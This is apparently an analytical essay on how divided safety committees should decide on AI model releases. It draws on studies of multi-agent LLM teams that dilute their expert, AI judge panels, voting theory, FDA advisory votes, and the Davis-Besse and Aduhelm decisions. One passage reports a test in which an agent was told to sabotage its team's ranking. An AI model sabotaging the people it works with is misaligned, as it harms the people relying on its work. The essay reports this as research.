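Researchers can repeat a discussion among a team of AI models many times, changing one thing at a time. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of four AI agents several tasks that psychologists had developed for people. In the moon-survival task, a crew has crash-landed on the moon and must rank 15 items, such as oxygen and a portable heater, by their usefulness. The score is the sum of how many places each item is from its position in NASA's ranking, so lower is better. A second task is similar but set at sea. In a third, the agents rank candidates for student president, and the information they all share points to the wrong one.

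In the main version of each task, one agent, the expert, received all the special information. Every agent first answered alone. The four agents then discussed the problem for four rounds, speaking in random order, and gave their final answers separately. The majority's answer counted as the team's. Only some teams knew which agent was the expert. The table shows the teams' average errors.

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
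|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

On the moon task, the teams' error was about 82% above the expert's even when they knew who the expert was. (The averages in the table give a smaller gap, presumably because Pappu and colleagues calculated the percentage for each run before averaging.) Naming the expert made a clear difference only on the student-president task. Discussion itself does not seem to cause the errors, since teams in which all four agents had the expert's information did about as well as one expert alone (last column).

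On the survival tasks, the researchers also explicitly told the agents to adopt the expert's complete ranking, to change an item only for a specific reason, and not to compromise or average. An automatic search for better wording eventually produced instructions to copy the expert exactly. These reduced the error on the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, which was still worse than the expert's 13.6 in that test.

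To find out what was going wrong, Pappu and colleagues had another AI model classify what the agents did in 30 conversations per task. Two people checked 50 of the conversations and agreed with 94% of the model's labels. In one exchange, the expert refused to move the heater up the list because the crew was on the sunlit side of the moon and had heated suits. Another agent acknowledged these points but proposed eighth place as a compromise.

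The more often non-experts proposed a middle ranking like this, the further the team fell behind its expert. The correlation was 0.55 on the moon task and 0.69 on the student-president task, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The gap also grew when the expert conceded more often (0.58 and 0.61) and shrank when the others deferred more often (−0.44 and −0.68). The trends on the sea task were in the same direction but too weak to rule out chance. These figures don't prove that compromise caused the errors, since a badly confused team might both propose more compromises and get more items wrong. But teams also fell further behind their expert as team size increased from two agents to four and eight, as one would expect if each extra member dilutes the expert's influence.

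The survival tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, small models that were already old when the paper appeared, so more capable models may defer more sensibly. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of larger models on five sets of 100 exam-style questions. The table gives the percentage they answered correctly.

| Question set | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one agent right |
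|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The paper's headline figure is that teams fall short by 6.3% to 41.1%, based on comparing the second column of results with the last. For Humanity's Last Exam, the gap is (47.5 − 28) / 47.5, or 41.1%. To reach the last column, a team would have to know which agent to trust on every question. The paper's conclusion applies these figures to teams that knew which agent was the expert, but they come from teams that did not. For teams that knew, the largest gap is 24%.

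Teams that knew who the expert was beat the best single model on four of the five sets. But they had unusual help, because for each question the researchers named as expert the agent that did best on it. Teams without that help trailed the best single model on all five sets. On four of them the gap was two points or less, which means little with 100 questions. The gap was large only on MATH-500, where one model was much better than its three teammates. The evidence that AI teams waste expertise is therefore strong for rankings, where a team can always propose a middle position, and much weaker for questions where the team must choose one answer.

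Pappu and colleagues contrast their agents with human teams, which earlier studies found do as well as their best member once they know who that is. This seems to conflict with the pairs who kept sharing decisions equally after seeing each other's scores. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ in how well an expert can explain the answer. Someone who understands the moon can explain why a compass is useless there, but nobody can explain why one flicker looked brighter than another. Reviewers who have watched a model get past a filter can demonstrate it, so they should seldom have to settle for the middle, but they have much less to show when they are warning about something that no test has yet produced.

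The same habit has one advantage. In another test, the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, but the results hardly got worse. Pappu and colleagues suspect that the discussion diluted the saboteur's influence just as it had diluted the expert's, although they ran each version only three times and included no expert in these teams. Giving each of four members an equal say limits the influence of bad reviewers as well as good ones. An executive who can't tell an expert from someone with a stake in an early launch might reasonably accept that tradeoff.

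### Panels of AI judges

Many developers now use AI models to grade the work of other AI models, often in panels, so later studies have looked at what these judges do when they disagree. They mostly find that discussion brings the judges' opinions closer together. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) repeated a group-polarization experiment with AI agents, and the results looked more like compromise than polarization. Telling the agents to say what they actually thought instead of settling in the middle made their discussions two and a half times as long, but their ratings stayed near the same middle. But in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), some families of models ended up outside the range of their starting opinions, which can't happen if each agent only averages its opinion with the others'.

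Agreement reached this way can destroy useful information. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that AI agents moved towards their peers more than people did. Following a better majority helped them, but following a worse one even once could cancel the advantage of having a strong member. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a single round of debate removed most of the disagreement between AI judges assessing whether computer code was correct. Extra evidence, such as the result of running the code, can change a panel's verdict only if the vote is close, and once debate has made the votes unanimous, they no longer show which verdicts were worth checking.

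Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula converts *n* judges whose errors have a correlation of *r* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two or two and a half independent votes. On one set of questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

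If the judges still disagree, someone has to decide how to combine their scores. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice, uses panels of three judges who decide whether an answer meets specific requirements. If two judges give a 1 and the third a 0, the average is 0.67, a score no judge gave. *DLawBench* therefore takes the median, or middle score, which here is 1. With only two judges there is no majority, so it uses the average.

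A panel can arrive at a middle score without averaging its members' scores. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that three human examiners marked 1, 7 and 8, because the marking rules did not cover the point in dispute. Three AI judges all gave it between 5.5 and 6, close to the human average of 5.3 but unlike any examiner's mark. Developers often choose AI judges by how closely they match the average human score. In this case, that method would favour judges that give middle marks and screen out any that agreed with the first examiner.

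## Which decision rule should a divided safety committee use?

If two reviewers disagree about whether a model is safe to release, the company needs a rule for what happens next. It could let either reviewer block the release, block it only if both object, release the model to fewer people, or ask someone else. Anyone who knows roughly how often the reviewers are wrong can work out which mistakes each rule will produce.

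Suppose two reviewers each flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If either can block a release, a dangerous model gets through only when both miss it, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A safe model gets through only when both clear it, which happens 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Together they therefore block 96% of dangerous models and 19% of safe ones. If both must object to block a release, they block 64% of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.8) and 1% of safe ones (0.1 × 0.1).

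Suppose the company splits the difference by giving the model to half of its potential users whenever the reviewers disagree. They disagree about 32% of dangerous models, so exposure to dangerous models is 4% + ½ × 32%, or 20% of the maximum. That is midway between the 4% and 36% that the other two rules allow.

| Rule | Exposure to dangerous models | Exposure to safe models lost |
|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer can block | 4% | 19% |
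| Both must object | 36% | 1% |
| Half exposure after a split vote | 20% | 10% |
| One reviewer working alone | 20% | 10% |
| A third reviewer breaks ties | 10.4% | 2.8% |

The compromise does exactly as well as one reviewer working alone. Releasing the model to half of the users gives the same expected exposure as tossing a coin to decide whose verdict counts, and a reviewer picked by a coin toss is no more accurate than either of them. Adding a third, equally good reviewer to break ties does better than the compromise in both columns. That reviewer would have to examine only about 19% of models if 5% of all models are dangerous.

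These figures are based on the assumption that half the users would cause half the harm. If half the users would cause 80% of the harm, because a single malicious user can do most of the damage, the compromise allows about 30% of the maximum harm from dangerous models instead of 20%.

### When a single veto is worth its cost

Compared with requiring both reviewers to object, a single veto stops an extra 32% of dangerous releases and an extra 18% of safe ones. Call the share of models that are dangerous *q*, the loss from releasing a dangerous one *L*, and the loss from blocking a safe one *B*. The veto is the better rule when

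0.32 × *q* × *L* > 0.18 × (1 − *q*) × *B*

If 5% of models are dangerous, *L* must be more than 10.7 times *B*. That condition is easily met for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but may not be for one whose worst fault is bad legal advice. The loss from half exposure is always midway between the losses from the other two rules, so on these assumptions half exposure can at best match the better of them.

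Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms choosing investments. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares three arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project needs every evaluator's approval, as a release does when each reviewer has a veto. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. A committee requires some number of approvals in between. Hierarchies reject more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones, so requiring more approvals is better when bad projects are common or especially costly.

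The choice of rule also affects how much reviewing is needed. Under a single veto, the second reviewer can skip any model that the first has already blocked. In the example, the first blocks 13.5% of models, so the second must examine the other 86.5%. If both must object to block a model, the second needs to examine only the 13.5% that the first objected to. More reviewers can reduce both kinds of error, but Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, points out that near-perfect reliability would take an unlimited number of fallible people, at unlimited cost.

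The rules differ less when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their verdicts is 0.5 for both dangerous and safe models, letting either reviewer veto a release stops 88% of dangerous releases and 14.5% of safe ones, while requiring both to object stops 72% and 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, the reviewers never disagree, so every rule stops 80% of dangerous releases and 10% of safe ones. If the correlation is the same for both kinds of model, it doesn't change which rule is better, because it shrinks the difference between the rules by the same proportion for dangerous and safe releases.

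Shared blind spots are a bigger problem. Suppose the reviewers' false alarms are independent but both use the same tests, so that their verdicts on dangerous models have a correlation of 0.8. Then 17% of dangerous models get past both reviewers, instead of 4%, and the reviewers disagree about only 6.4%. A veto adds little protection in this case, and *L* must be more than 53 times *B* to justify it. A split vote lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to under 2%, whereas with independent reviewers it raises the chance to nearly 9%. No voting rule can catch a danger that both reviewers miss, so the company would do better to replace one of them with someone who uses different tests.

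### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast cancer screening offers a large practical test of these rules. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a programme can recall her anyway, have them discuss the case until they reach a consensus, or bring in a third reader to arbitrate.

In 2018, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published an analysis of a year of English records covering 805,206 women. The first readers alone would have recalled 4.76% of them. Recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19%. With arbitration of the disagreements, the programme actually recalled 4.08%. It found 7,055 cancers, or about 8.8 per 1,000 women, and only the second reader had flagged 627 of them. Double reading with arbitration thus found more cancers than the first readers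 alone while recalling fewer women. (The count of cancers leaves out any that arbitration wrongly dismissed, since those women went home without further tests.)

The readers clearly did not err independently. If two readers each recalled 4.76% of women at random, about 9.3% of women would be recalled by at least one of them, but the records show only 6.19%. Some of the overlap is desirable, because both readers notice the same suspicious shapes. Some may occur because second readers at some centres can see the first reader's verdict.

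Norway uses consensus meetings instead. Solveig Hofvind and colleagues reported in 2009 that, in about a million screenings, the two readers disagreed about roughly 5% of women. Dismissing every disputed case would have missed nearly a quarter of the cancers the programme found, while recalling every one would have called back many healthy women, so it was worth looking at these cases again.

An AI company can copy the arbitration procedure used in breast screening more easily than it can match the results. Radiologists usually learn within weeks whether a recalled woman has cancer, so a screening programme can check its arbitrators' decisions against thousands of such cases. There is no comparable record for checking a third reviewer's decisions about a frontier model.

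### Reviewers who think about when their vote matters

So far each reviewer has voted on their own evidence. But if a single veto can block a release, an objection changes the decision only when everyone else approves. A reviewer who has noticed a warning sign may reason that if five capable colleagues found nothing, the sign is probably a false alarm, and so approve the release.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed how this reasoning can undermine unanimous juries. A jury that must be unanimous to convict is like a committee that must be unanimous to release. In their model, requiring unanimity can lead to high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

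Take six reviewers with the same accuracy as before, and assume that 5% of models are dangerous. A reviewer who sees a warning sign should put the chance of danger at about 30%. If the other five all saw nothing, it is only about 1 in 4,400. But if worried reviewers always approved, their approval would carry no information, and a worried colleague should object after all. The stable outcome is somewhere in between. Suppose releasing a dangerous model costs ten times as much as blocking a safe one, and worried reviewers approve a share *a* of the time. They will be indifferent between approving and objecting when the odds of danger, given that the others approved, equal 1 to 10:

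(1/19) × 8 × [(0.2 + 0.8*a*) / (0.9 + 0.1*a*)]⁵ = 0.1

This gives *a* ≈ 0.66, so reviewers hide about two-thirds of their warnings.

| Rule for six reviewers | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One objection blocks, honest votes | 0.006% | 47% |
| One objection blocks, strategic votes | 14% | 19% |
| Three objections block, honest votes | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Requiring three objections also leaves reviewers with no reason to hide what they saw. A vote then changes the outcome only when exactly two colleagues have objected, and in that case a reviewer should object if they have seen a warning sign and not otherwise.

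People do reason this way to some extent. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), groups of three or six had to work out which of two jars they had been given after each member drew one coloured ball from it. When conviction (choosing one particular jar) required unanimity, a large share of participants voted to convict even though their own ball pointed to the other jar. Contrary to the theory, though, groups wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority rule. The researchers could explain both results by allowing for mistakes in individual votes. Under unanimity, a single mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction.

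A single veto may therefore protect the public better than the strategic model suggests, partly because somebody will object for a poor reason. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2014) gives an argument for unanimity that doesn't depend on poor objections. If jurors can talk before they vote, or if a hung jury leads to a new trial, it can be rational for them to vote honestly, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than other rules. Safety reviewers normally talk before they vote. But *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) reports that Feddersen doubted that unanimity encourages discussion as much as people had thought.

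Both sides of this debate assume that members want the right decision, but members may also care about their own records. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* considers people who want their individual votes to prove correct, such as advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In a large committee, one vote is unlikely to change the outcome, so members have little reason to put the right decision ahead of their own records. An adviser who approves a harmful drug may face public blame, while few people will hear about a good drug that never reached the market.

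Reviewers may also be under someone's control. *When Consensus Acquits* examines a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict. The rule makes sense if someone can bribe or intimidate the judges, because a controlled panel is hardest to tell from an honest one when it is unanimous. If a company's chief executive appoints the reviewers, their unanimous approval of a valuable launch is weaker evidence of safety than the same vote from independent reviewers. One sensible response is to have an outsider check unanimous approvals as well as disputed ones.

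### How the FDA responds to divided advice

The FDA publishes unusually good records of how it responds to divided advice. Before a difficult drug decision, it may ask a panel of outside experts to discuss the evidence and vote in public, but the agency then decides for itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar arrangement, in which reviewers advise and executives decide, but at the FDA outsiders can compare the advice with the decision.

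*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. By the end of November 2022, the FDA had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that received a favourable vote (97%) and 20 of the 60 that received an unfavourable one. It had also approved four of the five drugs or new uses on which the panel tied. Five cases are far too few to show how the FDA generally treats ties, but they give no sign that it treats a tie as a rejection.

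*FDA Advisory Committee Outcomes*, by Ma, Singh and colleagues, looked in detail at 63 votes on new drugs between 2001 and 2010. Only 13% were close, with support for approval between one-third and two-thirds. Among drugs the FDA later approved, the median time from vote to approval was 191 days after a close vote, compared with 140 after strong support and 699 after weak support. The agency may have spent the extra time gathering information rather than compromising.

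The FDA is also more likely to depart from its advisers' recommendations when they are less united. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* that the agency acted against 22% of recommendations from 2008 to 2015. In three-quarters of those cases, it was more restrictive than its advisers. The FDA also rejected Zynquista, a diabetes drug, after its advisers split 8–8 in 2019 (BioWorld, *FDA to advisory committees*).

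Daval and colleagues seem to contradict this, since most of the disagreements they counted were approvals after unfavourable votes. The findings differ mainly because of timing. Zhang and colleagues counted a favourable vote as overruled if approval did not follow within a year. Brennan (2019) reports in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* that 29 of the 48 new products the FDA had held back in this way later won approval. In the later data, the median wait for approved drugs was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. New evidence may well have arrived in nearly two years, so many of the approvals after unfavourable votes did not ignore the panel. Quick approvals against strong opposition, such as the approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, are rare.

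The FDA may be rejecting its advisory panels' advice more often. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reported that the agency did so in three of seven cases that year, compared with 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024. But with so few cases, two different decisions would have brought the 2025 rate close to the earlier one.

These counts don't show how often the FDA compromised. The agency can approve a drug for fewer patients than the company wanted or add a stronger warning, and both are counted as approvals. Daval and colleagues could not systematically compare the approved uses with the advice, because the voting questions often didn't specify a use.

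Until 2007, members of FDA committees announced and explained their votes one after another. Since then, they have voted simultaneously and explained their votes afterwards. Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou analysed transcripts of 563 meetings from before and after the change in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*. The share of unanimous votes fell from around 45% to 26%. Members also covered more varied topics, spoke for more equal amounts of time and directed more of their questions to one another. Chan and Markou argue that when members can't hear their colleagues' votes before casting their own, they have more reason to find out what those colleagues know before the vote.

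The advice also seems to have improved. The FDA approved some of the drugs that panels recommended without a boxed warning, its most serious safety notice. Of these, 14 of 43 later received one under the old system, compared with 6 of 68 under the new one. Withdrawals from the market fell from 6 of 70 drugs to 5 of 145, but this difference could be due to chance. The panels did not become stricter, since they recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it. Newer drugs have had less time for problems to emerge, but Chan and Markou still found a large drop in boxed warnings after adjusting for this. Other things may also have changed around 2007. An AI company could adopt the same procedure at almost no cost, though it should expect its reviewers to look more divided.

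### Procedures against bad compromises

A committee that keeps talking until everyone agrees may still end up with a bad compromise. *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual for running meetings, warns that requiring unanimity, or something close to it, can become a form of tyranny. Members who don't want to oppose the leadership, cause controversy or hold up the group may settle on a false consensus that "satisfies no one, and for which no one really assumes responsibility". The manual recommends a clear debate followed by a majority vote. A majority can still choose badly, but its members have to say that they support the decision.

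A majority vote should cover the whole package, because reviewers can approve every part of a plan that they would all reject as a whole, as happened in the committee that dropped three precautions one by one. A final yes-or-no vote on the complete text would have caught that mistake and taken only a few minutes. Voting on every possible package takes much more work, since ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 packages, so someone has to choose a shortlist. Majority votes can also fail to produce a clear winner. If one reviewer ranks three packages X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and the third Z, X, Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one, so the order of voting decides the winner.

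In a final vote, reviewers can only choose between the compromise package and rejection. It is better to ask each reviewer privately whether they prefer the compromise to each of the original proposals, and separately whether they think it is riskier than each. In the earlier example where one group relied on filters and the other on limited access, meeting halfway nearly tripled the harm. If asked, both groups would have called the compromise riskier than either original. Reviewers may exaggerate their dislike of a compromise to get their own plan, but one who prefers even the rival plan to the compromise is conceding something against their own interest, which makes the answer more believable. Asking these questions takes perhaps an hour, but nobody seems to have tested whether they improve release decisions.

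Written dissents take more time, and they can harden positions or discourage frankness if reviewers expect the documents to leak. But they record what each side asked for, so people can later distinguish a compromise from an override. Some experimental evidence supports encouraging dissent. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people came up with more original ideas after facing someone who really disagreed than after facing someone assigned to play devil's advocate. This supports having real dissenters on the committee, but it is only weak evidence for requiring them to write a memo.

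Final-offer arbitration prevents the arbitrator from splitting the difference by requiring them to choose one side's proposal unchanged. Major League Baseball has settled salary disputes this way since the 1970s. The rule is meant to encourage each side to make a reasonable offer to avoid losing. How close the offers get depends on how well the sides can predict the arbitrator's view. Suppose a launch team and a red team both believe that the arbitrator's preferred launch delay is normally distributed, with a mean of three months and a standard deviation of one month. If each side tries only to get the best average delay for itself, the launch team will offer 1.75 months and the red team will ask for 4.25, a gap of about 2.5 months, or √(2π) standard deviations. If they were twice as uncertain about the arbitrator's view, the gap would double.

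This procedure has been tested more than most, with mixed results. In a 1992 laboratory comparison, Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues found that it led to at least as many unresolved disputes as ordinary arbitration. Its larger drawback for safety is that the arbitrator can't choose a good middle option that neither side proposed, such as leaving both mine shafts open. The arbitrator would also need to choose between whole packages, because picking the launch team's safeguards and the red team's user limit separately could create another untested mixture.

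The last procedure is to accept a middle policy on condition that it tightens automatically. A company might release a model to half of its users and agree in advance to cut off access after a certain number of successful attacks. Access would return only when reviewers approved it. Without such a rule, the people who wanted the launch may get to decide whether the evidence is bad enough to cut off access. FDA panels have tried something similar, and Daval and colleagues describe three votes in which panels advised the agency to wait for a trial. The FDA waited for the results before approving a new use of one cancer drug, pembrolizumab, but approved two others, selinexor and olaparib, before their results were available. It could do this because the panels' advice was not binding.

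Automatic conditions need reliable monitoring, and false alarms will interrupt service for legitimate users. How good the monitoring must be depends on the stakes. In the earlier example of two independent reviewers, a split vote means a nearly 9% chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose the company releases the model to half of its users, and expands the release soon enough that a safe model loses only a quarter of its benefits. If releasing a dangerous model is about 11 times as bad as blocking a safe one, a full release and a block are equally good, and the limited release is better than either even if the automatic condition prevents no harm. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad, the condition must prevent at least 84% of the harm that the limited release would otherwise cause. If it can't, the company should block the model whenever the reviewers disagree.

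## What happened when regulators and governments chose a middle course?

Outsiders seldom learn what each side asked for before a compromise, but official investigators later published much of that record in three cases: the inspection of an American nuclear reactor in 2001, the approval of an Alzheimer's drug in 2021 and the invasion of Cuba in 1961. Critics have attacked all three as bad compromises, but only the invasion comes close to being worse than both alternatives. The compromise date for the reactor inspection fell between the two proposed dates, and its risk was also between theirs. The drug compromise had influential supporters.

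### Davis-Besse: halfway between two dates

In 2001, the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina turned out to have cracks in its nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A badly cracked nozzle could shoot out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. In August, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, asked similar plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. A plant has to shut down for the inspection, so FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to shut the plant down for refuelling anyway.

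GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes what happened next. In mid-September, NRC staff thought that running the plant past December would satisfy only one of their five safety principles, and they later doubted even that one. They drafted a shutdown order. At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and name an operator who would start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within several days.

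The midpoint between 31 December and 31 March is 14 February, so the two sides split the difference almost exactly. The other concessions were worth less than they seemed. One NRC official called them "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow the cracks in seven weeks. Staff did think that an operator with no other duties would reduce the risk significantly, but they learned only after approving the deal that FirstEnergy planned to add the task to an operator's regular work.

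Soon after the plant shut down, workers found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the six inches of steel in the vessel's lid, probably over several years. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in. The lining was never meant to withstand the pressure and had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. GAO calls this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

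### What the regulators knew

Some NRC officials had accepted the February date largely because of a calculation. The agency estimated that a nozzle had about a 1-in-50 chance per year of failing and causing a leak. It then used FirstEnergy's estimate that such a leak had about a 1-in-370 chance of damaging the core:

(2 × 10⁻²) × (2.7 × 10⁻³) = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year

That is about 1 in 18,500 per year. The NRC estimated about 1 in 200,000 for seven extra weeks, though seven weeks' share of the annual figure is closer to 1 in 140,000. Either way, the estimate was well above the levels the agency's guidance treated as too high.

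| Added risk of core damage | NRC estimate for Davis-Besse | Upper limit in NRC guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Per year | 1 in 18,500 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Over the seven weeks | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2 million |

NRC officials defended the decision by saying that the risk was temporary and that they had sometimes allowed much higher risks at other plants.

The true risk was higher still because, as three engineering professors who advised GAO pointed out, the calculation left out corrosion. The NRC's staff seem to have assumed that leaking water would flash into steam and leave a harmless dry deposit. Yet this kind of corrosion had been found at French plants in the previous decade, and an internal NRC memo of 1994 had concluded that a leak could corrode the lid. The agency set the problem aside because some analyses suggested that the damage would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous.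 The NRC also did not calculate a margin of error, which the professors thought would have been large enough to make the estimate's value questionable.

GAO could not say whether the decision was reasonable. The NRC had no written guidance on when to shut down a plant, so it used its guidance on licence changes instead. It kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision, and it took a year to send FirstEnergy its reasons.

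In a more critical report in December 2002, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The report also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would act. But the NRC could not prove that the nozzles were leaking until somebody shut down the reactor and looked.

The inspector general also found that the NRC had chosen 31 December because it gave plants a practical five months to prepare, not because of any scientific analysis. When others challenged the deadline, staff couldn't explain why 31 December was safer than 1 January. Almost any deadline can be challenged in the same way, one day at a time, so a reviewer who defends only a date can lose months. A limit on total risk is easier to defend, because each extra day uses up some of it.

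The NRC's chairman replied for the commissioners, who accepted part of one finding and unanimously rejected the other four. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, pointed out that the agency had always allowed plants to justify a later date. The inspector general had also found that the expert staff unanimously agreed that the cracks raised no significant safety concern before 16 February. The inspection then showed that the cracks' type and size were within the range the staff had predicted. Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to blame the staff for corrosion they hadn't known about.

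This is a good defence of what the staff said about cracks, but they agreed less than it suggests. One official told GAO that he had favoured a shutdown order because the data couldn't rule out a nozzle failure. Others had worried about letting the plant run but had not told managers that the cracks made it unsafe. Of those who supported the deal, some relied on the risk estimate and at least one ignored it. Being right about the cracks also mattered little, because a different problem had nearly broken through the lid.

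The February date was neither side's first choice, but both accepted it. It was less risky than FirstEnergy's proposal and riskier than the NRC's, because every week of operation added some danger. The later weeks were probably the most dangerous because the hole was growing, so FirstEnergy may have removed more than half of the extra risk in its original plan by giving up the last six weeks.

How much the NRC conceded depends on what would have happened without a deal. The official in charge of reactor regulation told the inspector general that he had never intended to issue the shutdown order, because he lacked a legal basis. If so, the plant would otherwise have run until March, and the compromise made the public safer. Meserve replied that no senior staff member remembered hearing these doubts, and that the NRC would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify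 a later date. In that case, the plant would have shut down in December, and the compromise added seven weeks of danger.

An inspection in December would have found almost the same hole. The worst mistake was treating the leaks as harmless for years, and because the regulator and the company had both made it, splitting the difference between them could not correct it.

### Aduhelm: approval by a route the advisers had not discussed

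Biogen's drug Aduhelm clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The dispute was about whether this helps patients. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of identical design because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. When the rest of the data came in, one trial had succeeded. Its high-dose patients declined less than those on a placebo, by 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial did not succeed, and its high-dose patients did slightly worse than the placebo group.

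In November 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. Five thought Biogen had strong evidence that the drug affected amyloid, and six were uncertain. But the official leading the review told the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit, so the advisers never considered whether to approve the drug based on its effect on amyloid.

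The FDA often uses accelerated approval, a middle course between standard approval and rejection. Standard approval requires evidence that a drug improves how patients feel, function or survive. Accelerated approval requires an effect on some other measure, such as the size of a tumour, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company must then run another trial to confirm that benefit. According to HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the health department's inspector general, the FDA's drug centre approved 307 drugs this way from 1992 to 2023.

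On 31 March and 7 April 2021, the drug centre consulted an internal council of senior staff. The minutes are in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), a collection of documents from an inquiry by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce. One council member thought the evidence was good enough for standard approval. Most disagreed, and most recommended a third trial. One warned that wrongly approving the drug would be worse than wrongly rejecting it, because millions of people might take a drug that didn't help them or that harmed them.

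In the minutes, only one person, described as a senior leader, argued for accelerated approval, the route the FDA took two months later. This person pointed out that the disease is progressive and irreversible, and that patients were willing to accept some uncertainty. The council didn't discuss the idea further because nobody had presented it as an option. Nobody asked the other members for their views on it, so the minutes don't show that they opposed it.

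The idea gained support quickly. The same committees' staff report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), describes a meeting on 26 April at which the FDA's new-drugs and neuroscience offices recommended accelerated approval. Patrizia Cavazzoni, director of the drug centre, agreed, as did the heads of the FDA's biologics and cancer centres and the directors of clinical pharmacology and medical policy. The head of biostatistics dissented because she thought the evidence didn't justify any kind of approval. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June.

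The news outlet Healthcare Dive reported that officials had "coalesced around a middle path". In an interview for Pink Sheet's *Aduhelm's 'Complex' Circumstances Drove Extensive In-House Advice Process Before Accelerated Approval*, FDA officials denied that the middle path had been a "default" and said that accelerated approval fit "like a glove". The inspector general's review of the files partly supports their account, because it found three camps among the reviewers.

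| Preferred outcome | Who preferred it |
|---|---|
| No approval | Office of Biostatistics |
| Accelerated approval | Directors of the drug centre, the Office of New Drugs and the Office of Neuroscience |
| Standard approval | The neuroscience office's clinical lead and the Office of Clinical Pharmacology |

The middle policy was therefore the first choice of three powerful people. The clinical pharmacology director, whose office had wanted standard approval, accepted it. Still, they turned to it only after the council had responded badly to the case for standard approval. Peter Stein, the director of the Office of New Drugs, wrote that the evidence of benefit fell short of what standard approval required, but that patients were "desperate" for treatments.

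### The question nobody put to the advisers

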